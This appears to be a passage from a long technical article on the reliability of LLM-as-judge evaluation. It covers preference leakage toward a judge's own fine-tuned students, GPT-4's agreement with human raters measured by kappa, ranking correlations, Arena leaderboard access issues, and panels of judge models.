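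- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, starting from base versions that had not yet learned to answer instructions from another model's output. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then each judged the fine-tuned models against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

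The measure compares how two judges rate the same pair of students. Let a₁ be the win rate that the first judge gives its own student, and m₁ the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. With a₂ and m₂ defined the same way for the second judge and its student, the preference leakage score is

½ × [(a₁ − m₁) / m₁ + (a₂ − m₂) / m₂].

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is, in relative terms, 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above the two judges' average of 54.05% for that student. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

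The two judges were 18.3 points apart, or about nine points each from their midpoint, so the 18.4% does not mean that each judge added 18 points to its student's win rate. The score also doesn't measure which judge is closer to the truth. To find out, three people compared answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

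The effect varied greatly between pairs of judges. Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were −0.1% and 1.7%. A score near zero can also arise when both judges favor the same responses, so it doesn't show that both are unbiased. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its scores with GPT-4o were 10.4% and 11.7%.

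Li and colleagues then varied the relation and the training method, using Mistral students from the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| How the judge's preferences reached the student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's own answers | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a student of the judge, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a student of the judge, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% |
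| Fine-tuning on answers from a close relative of the judge | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a more distant relative | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| DPO on the judge's labels | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Four of the judge's answers shown as examples, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% |

The row for close relatives is closest to common practice with AlpacaEval 2, because the data came from GPT-4o and the related judge was GPT-4 Turbo. A score of 7.6% corresponds to a gap of about eight points between the two judges, or four points each, which is enough to matter for a paper reporting a gain of a few points.

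The DPO result suggests that training on a model's labels causes much less leakage than training on its answers. In that experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on human-written answers. It then generated both answers in each pair, and GPT-4o or Gemini supplied only the labels. The AlpacaEval score of 2.7% is no larger than some of the scores for GPT-4o and Llama, where the researchers found no leakage. DPO on UltraFeedback may cause more leakage, because GPT-4 wrote many of the answers in that dataset.

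### Why leakage is hard to detect

Evaluators test for self-preference using answers they know the judge wrote. To test for preference leakage, they need to know what the candidate was trained on, which developers often don't disclose. A small share of the training data may be enough to cause leakage. Li and colleagues mixed one model's answers with human-written text or other models' answers in different proportions, and found that leakage grew with that model's share, with no threshold below which it vanished.

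The judges also do poorly at recognising their students' answers. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time when asked whether its student had written an answer, and 52.0% of the time when it had to choose between two answers. But in the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 could often identify its own text. The students' answers do differ detectably, since a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the right one 82.4% of the time. A judge's failure to recognise an answer therefore doesn't rule out that the answer's style affects its verdict.

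To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping the content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, changing the style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial didn't help; on comparisons that people had already judged, a measure of its one-sided errors rose from 17.8 to 18.3.

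The AlpacaEval developers also put their warning about models fine-tuned on GPT-4's output at the top of the *Leaderboard*, but it is unclear how much leakage has changed the rankings. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Arena. But they compared only three Vicuna models, a shift of one place between rankings is common, and Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, not specifically on GPT-4's answers.

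### Tests made by a related model

The prompts can also favour models related to the judge. AlpacaEval reuses AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, 80 of which GPT-4 wrote for the Vicuna evaluation. GPT-4 Turbo helped select Arena-Hard's prompts.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. When an independent metric scored the translations, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on their own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The researchers attribute much of this advantage to repetitive, recognisable text in languages the models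 write poorly.

On English prompts like those on Arena, Gemini and Claude showed almost no such advantage. GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.2 places higher than the other two models ranked it, but it also ranked both rivals about 0.1 places higher, so only around half of its advantage seems specific to itself. This suggests that the 80 GPT-4-written questions in AlpacaEval have a small effect at most. *Silencer* (2025), which measures similar biases in model-generated benchmarks, reports that some models generally score too low on them, so a generated test can also be unfair to particular models that didn't write it.

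*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) introduces AlignEval, a benchmark that scores a model on its judgments instead of its answers. The model judges 2,671 pairs of answers from Arena-Hard, and its score is its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, measured by kappa. The benchmark relies on a finding that models whose verdicts agree with GPT-4o's also tend to write answers that GPT-4o prefers. When 15 models were ranked by each of these two abilities on Arena-Hard's prompts, the rankings had a correlation of 0.97. That result used only pairs on which GPT-4o gave the same verdict whichever answer was shown first, which excluded about half of them.

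Liu and colleagues also made a version with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each version favoured models from its labeller's family. Among 23 models, an earlier GPT-4o ranked second with GPT-4o's labels and joint seventh with Claude's, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked tenth with GPT-4o's labels and first with Claude's. The researchers warn that fine-tuning a model to act as a judge could raise its score without improving its alignment. Training on GPT-4o's preference labels would be a natural way to do this, even unintentionally, because the benchmark tests for the preferences those labels teach.

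### An invented example

Suppose two research groups start from the same model, whose answers human raters would prefer to the baseline's on 25% of prompts. Group A trains it with method A on GPT-4's labels, and group B trains it with method B on human labels. Human raters would give each new model a win rate of 30%, so the methods are equally good.

Now suppose that opening an answer with a summary in bold raises its chance of winning by ten points when GPT-4 is the judge, but makes no difference to people. The starting model writes such a summary in 30% of its answers, which raises its score by 3 points to 28%. GPT-4's labels reward the summaries, so model A learns to write them in 60% of its answers and scores 30 + 6 = 36%. Model B is trained on human labels, which don't reward them, so it still writes them in 30% of its answers and scores 30 + 3 = 33%. The papers would report gains of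 eight points for method A and five for method B, although human judges would find a gain of five for both.

To find the cause, the groups would have to train both methods on both sets of labels.

| | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 36% | 33% |
| Method B | 36% | 33% |

The difference comes from the labels, not the method. If group B then tried ten settings and kept the one with the highest GPT-4 win rate, it might end up with a model that happens to write more summaries. That model's score would catch up with method A's, again with no benefit that people would notice.

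### When learning GPT-4's preferences is progress

Preference training, however, is supposed to teach a model what people like. If GPT-4's preferences mostly match theirs, learning those preferences is progress, and successful training should raise the GPT-4 win rate. Some of the apparent leakage may even be a fair reward for good habits that the candidate learned from GPT-4, such as answering every part of a question.

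The evidence gives this reply some support. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's scores agreed with people's preferences 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets of human preferences. The best earlier open reward model with results on all four reached 60.1%. AlpacaFarm's human raters also found a six-point gain from training on GPT-4's labels. Its simulated raters largely shared people's taste in style, choosing the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people.

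Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's grades for their trained model against those of three human raters and Claude 3 Sonnet. On the same 266 comparisons, the model's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 64.3% with people and 76.1% with Claude. If GPT-4 had strongly favoured a model trained on its own output, Claude should have given a lower win rate than GPT-4 did. However, the opponents were older OpenAI models, so GPT-4's preference for its own family may have lowered the trained model's win rate. GPT-4 and the human raters were close on average but differed widely on individual benchmarks. Counting ties as half a win, people gave the model 77% on one benchmark where GPT-4 gave it 62%, and 56% on another where GPT-4 gave it 70%.

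This check shows that people liked the trained model better than its opponents, but not how much of the 16.8-point gain they would have seen, because the human raters did not judge the model as it was before training. To separate progress from leakage, raters need to compare the versions before and after training against the same baseline. If human ratings show about the same gain as GPT-4's, the model has learned something people value. If GPT-4's ratings show a ten-point gain and human ratings show none, as with AlpacaFarm's noisy labels, the model has mostly learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly.

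When human ratings are too expensive, a judge from an unrelated model family can provide evidence, though it is weaker because the judge may share GPT-4's bias toward length and formatting. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style before judging them tests whether the gain depends on presentation. When a paper claims that one method is better than another, the most useful experiment is to train a model with each on the same data, as AlpacaFarm did.

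## Checking GPT-4 against human raters

The main evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for human raters comes from two sets of human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected in 2023. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

The first set of human judgments came from the 58 expert raters on MT-Bench, who each judged at least 20 questions and earned about $35 an hour. They compared two anonymous answers at a time, following instructions much like GPT-4's prompt. They could declare a tie but were asked to do so sparingly. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, they could also see a reference solution. The second set was a random sample of 3,000 votes from Arena's first month, cast from 2,114 IP addresses. These voters were unpaid and wrote their own prompts.

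Agreement here means the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater, or two different raters, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Zheng and colleagues calculated it in two ways. The first counts a tie as a third verdict, and records a tie for GPT-4 whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its choice. The second leaves out every comparison in which either verdict was a tie.

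| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena user | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena user | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and an Arena user | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The well-known agreement figure of over 80% comes from the last column, which leaves out ties. For the first turn, this reduced the comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert from 1,343 to 859, removing pairs that included those on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. With ties counted, GPT-4 still agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates were around 65%.

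In the Arena rows, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 come close to GPT-4 in the last column, even though the order of the answers decided many of their verdicts. The column hides this weakness because it excludes ties, which made up about half of their comparisons and 37% of GPT-4's.

The table also doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than an expert. Its four-point lead on the first turn has a standard error of at least two points. A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people.

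When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This suggests that many questions had more than one defensible verdict. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was right, because GPT-4's explanations can look just as reasonable when position bias produced the verdict, as in the example about business etiquette in Japan.

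Agreement was well below 80% among the crowd workers who judged AlpacaEval's pairs. One worker matched the most common choice of three others only 66% of the time. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters matched the workers' most common choice about as often, so here too, model judges agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other.

### What 80% agreement is worth

Two raters who guess between two answers will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

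κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater gives each verdict. If the judge and the human raters both choose each side half the time, pₑ is 0.5, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. Suppose a weak candidate competes with a GPT-4 baseline, and the judge and the human raters each prefer the baseline on 80% of prompts. If their choices were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of prompts. Observed agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A judge that always chose the baseline would also agree with the human raters on 80% of prompts, but its kappa would be zero.

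This works only if the calculation labels each verdict by the model chosen. If it instead labels them "first answer" and "second answer", and the order is random, both labels are equally common. The judge that always chooses the baseline then gets a kappa of 0.6.

If all possible verdicts were equally common, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on the first turn would correspond to a kappa of 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Agreement between two experts would correspond to 0.62 without ties and about 0.45 with them. AlpacaEval's 66% agreement would correspond to 0.32.

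### Easy pairs and close pairs

How often GPT-4 and people agree depends heavily on which models they compare. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. The six models in their study ranged from LLaMA-13B, an untuned base model, to GPT-4. Almost any judge can tell a failed answer from a good one, and such pairs raise the average. For example, a test with equal numbers of obvious pairs at 97% agreement and close pairs at 73% would average 85%.

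Papers on training methods mostly compare close pairs, such as one model before and after training, or two methods applied to the same starting model. For these pairs, GPT-4's agreement with human raters is nearer to 70%, a kappa of 0.4 if both sides win equally often. Even 70% may be too high, because GPT-4 contradicts itself most often on close pairs. Those contradictory verdicts count as ties, so leaving out ties removes more of the close pairs.

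Pairs can also be hard because the worse answer looks better. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ReIFE*, tested judges on four datasets of human-labelled pairs, two of them from an earlier collection called LLMBar. One of these has ordinary pairs, and the other has adversarial pairs, in which the answer that fails to follow the instruction is superficially more appealing. With a simple prompt, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right answer in 95.5% of the ordinary pairs and 79.3% of the adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 dropped from 82.5% to 36.4%, which is worse than guessing.

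The judging prompt also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the simple prompt with AlpacaEval's, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.2% on adversarial pairs but rose from 79.8% to 83.7% on MT-Bench's pairs. Anyone who had checked the two prompts only against MT-Bench's votes would have chosen AlpacaEval's, despite its lower accuracy on adversarial pairs.

### Newer tests of the claim

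*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-4o but not the original GPT-4. The judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 83.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.45.

Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute this gap, can explain only part of it. With two equally likely verdicts, 83.2% agreement would give a kappa of 0.66, and with three it would give 0.75. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas seem to include. With three equally likely verdicts, a kappa of 0.45 means agreement of about 63%, close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. The newer results therefore mostly confirm the older ones and show how much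 reported agreement depends on the measure used.

They also show that MT-Bench's votes are of little use for distinguishing one good judge from another. Norman and colleagues ran the same judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness instead of preference.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
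| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

The experts' disagreements with each other probably limit how well any judge can do on MT-Bench. The table shows that a judge can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still be poor at recognizing correct answers. GPT-4o matched the correct label on only 66.7% of JudgeBench's pairs.

Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness, and checking for position bias separately from consistency. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges they tested for consistency, but it also had the strongest position bias.

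*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines the other half of the original claim, that model judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Studies of model judges in software engineering often measure how well the judge agrees with the median of several human ratings, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a median evens out individual raters' errors and is easier to match. For a fairer comparison, the paper also measures how well each person agrees with the median of the remaining raters.

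They applied this to grades that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had given in earlier studies, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. One task was to rate how well 400 commit messages (developers' notes on changes to code) explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the median of the six human raters was 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 agreement between each rater and the median of the other five. The raters' agreement with each other was only 0.69, which made GPT-4 seem better than people when its 0.75 was compared with that figure. The gap in people's favor was larger for how well the messages described the change itself (0.65 for people and 0.41 for GPT-4) and for the content of summaries of Java code (0.84 for people and 0.58 for GPT-4 Turbo).

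GPT-4 Turbo also seemed to beat human raters on the summaries they disagreed about most. But when He and colleagues put another human rater in its place, that person seemed to beat them by even more. Choosing summaries because certain raters disagree about them guarantees low agreement among those raters, which makes anyone else look good in comparison.

These results show that parity with people on MT-Bench doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. They don't refute Zheng and colleagues' results, because the tasks here used rating scales and covered only software, while Zheng and colleagues compared both GPT-4 and people with individual votes. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who compared model judges with people on many language tasks, recommend checking a judge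 against human labels for each task before using it.

### From single verdicts to rankings

All of these figures measure verdict-level agreement, which is how often the judge and humans choose the same answer in individual comparisons. A leaderboard depends on ranking-level agreement, which is how closely the judge's ordering of models matches the ordering from human votes. A judge can often disagree with humans on individual comparisons and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

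Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching programs, in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Soumik's later one. The judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another on these answers, so nearly all the disagreements between judges and people were the judges' mistakes. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a chance-corrected agreement with people of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the text did about as well (0.64 and 0.99). Yet some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers gave a model a score more than ten points away from the human score.

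Whether wrong verdicts spoil a ranking depends on how they are distributed. Suppose that a judge picks the wrong answer on a fraction e of prompts, regardless of which model wrote it. A candidate that deserves a win rate of w then gets

w′ = (1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = e + (1 − 2e)w.

As long as the judge's error rate e is below one half, a better candidate still gets a higher score, so the order will be right if there are enough prompts. But the differences between scores shrink. With e = 0.3, a real difference of ten points becomes four. The sampling error stays about the same, so it takes roughly six times as many prompts to detect the difference.

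Even rare errors can reverse a ranking if they favour one model. Suppose the true win rates against the baseline are 52% for model X and 50% for model Y. A judge that is wrong on a quarter of all prompts, evenly across models, gives them 51% and 50%, which ranks them correctly. A second judge makes no mistakes about X but counts 5% of Y's comparisons as wins when they are losses, so it gives them 52% and 55%. The second judge is right 97.5% of the time but ranks the models wrongly, and using more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. Preferences for length, formatting or familiar text can produce errors of this kind.

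*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well judges rank models, using 63 models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. The 48 judges were ten language models, each used with four scoring methods, and eight reward models. The paper compared each judge's ranking with Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Kendall correlation, 0.83. GPT-4o and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters both reached 0.82. A correlation of 0.82 means that GPT-4o and Arena's voters put about 176 of the 1,953 possible pairs of models in opposite orders.

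The judges that did best on single pairs of answers were not always the best at ranking models. The scoring method mattered almost as much as the choice of judge. Most language-model judges, except GPT-4o, ranked models more accurately when they graded each answer by itself than when they compared it with a stored GPT-4 answer, as Arena-Hard does. Some judges also exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models, so their win rates can be far from those people would give even when the order is right.

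Recent judges can still rank systems well even when they agree poorly with human raters on single votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with Arena votes. Their median kappa was only 0.22, but two of them ranked nine systems almost as the voters did.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

With its length correction, AlpacaEval 2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Arena across 38 models. Spearman's measure depends on d, the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings:

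ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose the judge swaps the models that people ranked first and second, then those ranked third and fourth, and so on down the list of 38. Every model is then one place off, so the sum of the squared rank differences, d², is 38 and the correlation is still 0.996. A correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a sum of about 183, or a typical error of a little over two places per model.

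The correlation is high because most pairs of models on such a list are far apart. A judge that can tell the weakest third of the list from the middle third, and the middle from the strongest, already achieves a high correlation. Two versions of one model after different training would probably be neighbours on the list, and a judge could get the order of neighbours wrong every time and still reach a correlation of 0.98.

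AlpacaFarm's comparison of six models trained from the same starting point is more relevant to training methods. Its simulated judges ranked the models almost as people did, but also found a gain that people did not, so judges that rank methods well can still get the size of a gain wrong.

### How reliable the human votes are

Treating human votes as the truth makes a judge look worse when the votes are noisy. Suppose that each AlpacaEval worker had the same chance, independently of the others, of choosing the answer that most people would prefer. For a worker to match the majority of three others 66% of the time, that chance would have to be about 74%. A judge that always chose the generally preferred answer would then agree with a single worker only 74% of the time. By the same reasoning, the limit is about 89% for MT-Bench's experts, who agreed with each other on 81% of first-turn pairs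 without ties. GPT-4's 85% agreement with the experts is not far below that limit.

Comparing GPT-4 with the majority of several human votes should remove some of the noise in individual votes. When Zheng and colleagues did this, agreement stayed at 85%. But they had only 1,343 expert votes for 821 first-turn comparisons, so the "majority" was often a single vote. Disagreement among Arena's users can't be measured from their votes, because each user writes a new prompt and is the only one to vote on it.

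A ranking based on many votes mostly averages out random errors, but not shared tastes. Arena's voters and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, so they may agree on a pair even when the longer answer is worse. They may also miss the same factual errors. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by human preference, which would be unnecessary if the votes already reflected accuracy well.

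### Unequal access to Arena

Arena's ranking also depends on which models its users see and which versions developers submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the highest measured score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

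They also found large differences in access to data. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The removals matter because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that results against different opponents at different times are comparable.

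Developers can raise their models' scores by training on Arena data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, such training can raise a model's score in both the human ranking and the automatic one. The two rankings would still agree, even if the model had not improved on other prompts.

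Several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

Arena disputed the study's figure for the share of open models, putting it at 40.9% rather than the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The gap seems to come from different definitions, because the published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. Arena also rejected the claim that private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more. According to The Decoder, Arena stressed that only the publicly released version of a model enters the ranking.

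In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena argued that the effect of choosing the best version fades quickly as users cast new votes. It promised to mark retired models and, when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version whose style voters like best. Llama 4 shows that developers optimize for this. Meta entered a different version from the one it released to the public. Arena said, in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, that Meta should have made clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

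Arena can still be used to check GPT-4, since large differences between models would still show up despite distortions of this size. But small differences in Arena's ranking are a poor standard for deciding whether a judge has ordered two similar models correctly. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has also published AutoEval scores, which rate new models before enough people have voted. Researchers who check a judge against Arena's ratings need to leave these scores out, because they don't come from human votes on the new model.

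## Checking GPT-4 against other judges

Few studies that use a model as a judge check it against people. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language generation papers that put the share below 8%. Researchers usually check against another model instead. For example, a group whose training method gains five points with GPT-4 as judge repeats the comparison with a model from Google or Anthropic, or with a panel of models whose votes it combines. If the gain reappears, the group treats it as confirmed.

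This reasoning assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose two judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of comparisons and both are wrong on 4%, so a verdict they share is right 94% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) extends this to larger groups. If every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, a second judge will often repeat the first one's error and seem to confirm it.

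### Swapping the judge

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preprint from November 2026, tested this check on 4,000 Arena battles, each with one prompt, two answers and one user's vote. The battles covered 33 pairings of nine models from 2025. Five current models judged every battle with the answers in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie. GPT-4 was not one of the judges, so the results are evidence of how reliable the check is rather than how well GPT-4 judges.

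| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall correlation with voters' ranking | Model pairs in the opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the rankings stable if the median Kendall correlation was above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The median kappa was 0.22. The method lowers this figure because the sample contains no battles in which the user voted for a tie, while the judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles, each of which counts as a disagreement.

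Luna may have done poorly because the researchers ran it with reasoning turned off. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did. They may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation than Arena's users do, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers then looked at the 23 pairings in which the human votes had a statistically significant winner. They used the three cheapest judges, one from each company, and counted how often a judge also found a significant winner and how often that winner was the voters' choice.

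| Source of the conclusion | Pairings with a conclusion (of 23) | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, conclusions shared by two judges matched the human votes 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single judge's conclusions. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other did not improve reliability, because both got the same pairing wrong. Researchers who checked Haiku's conclusions against Luna's would have lost 15 of 23, and the remaining eight would have been no more reliable. Without human votes, they could not have known whether their second judge was more like Flash-Lite or Luna.

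Choosing the right judge helped more than collecting more verdicts. With 25 verdicts per pairing, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner in 22 of the 23 pairings, while samples of human votes had to contain at least 50 to do so in eight of them. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Sonnet did not reliably pick the voters' winner in 6 pairings, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16.

In battles where all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the user's vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with users were independent, the rate would have been 3.5%. This looks like shared bias, but the researchers warn that each battle has only one vote. If that user chose the answer most people would like less, three good judges will all disagree with the vote.

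Noisy votes could explain the whole excess. Suppose that one vote in four goes against the general preference, which is about the rate implied by AlpacaEval's crowd workers, and that each judge independently misses the general preference 15% of the time. Each judge then contradicts the vote in 32.5% of battles. If these contradictions were independent of one another, all three judges would contradict the vote in 3.4% of battles. The actual figure would be 15.6%, even though the judges share no bias. The same caution applies to Arena's finding that voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time.

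Averages over many battles are better evidence that the judges share preferences. All five judges scored models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, by 3 to 19 points on average. All five could therefore rate a Mistral model worse than its rival even if users prefer the Mistral model, and switching between these judges would not change the finding.

### Juries of models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere argue for combining judges. They built a panel from three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with Arena's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena's voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost about a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

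Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges reduces biases that only one judge has. If one of three judges adds nine points to its own model family's win rates and the other two are neutral, the panel adds only three. But if all three add nine points for longer answers, the panel does too.

Part of the panel's lead came from GPT-4's weak performance. Each of the panel's three small models, used alone, matched Arena's ranking better than GPT-4 did, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.73. Combining them raised the correlation only about 0.05 above that of the best single model. In another test, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4's kappa with human raters ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 depending on the prompt, and the best prompt told it not to overthink. The panel reached 0.76 with a standard prompt.

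*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has every model on the leaderboard judge the others. A new model is first compared with the one in the middle of the list, and all the rest vote on their answers. If it wins, it is compared with the model in the middle of the upper half, and so on until it has a rough position, which takes about six rounds in a list of 66. The method then compares it with its neighbours to find its exact place. Votes from higher-ranked models count for more, and the method corrects for style as Arena does.

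The resulting ranking of 66 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Arena's, compared with 0.935 for AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues, who presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026, credit the variety of judges. However, their system also differs from AlpacaEval in its questions and its style correction, and MixEval, a benchmark with fixed answers and no panel, reached 0.965. They also keep the questions whose rankings are closest to the average over all questions, which favours consensus. If most of the judges share a preference, this step tends to keep questions whose rankings reflect it.

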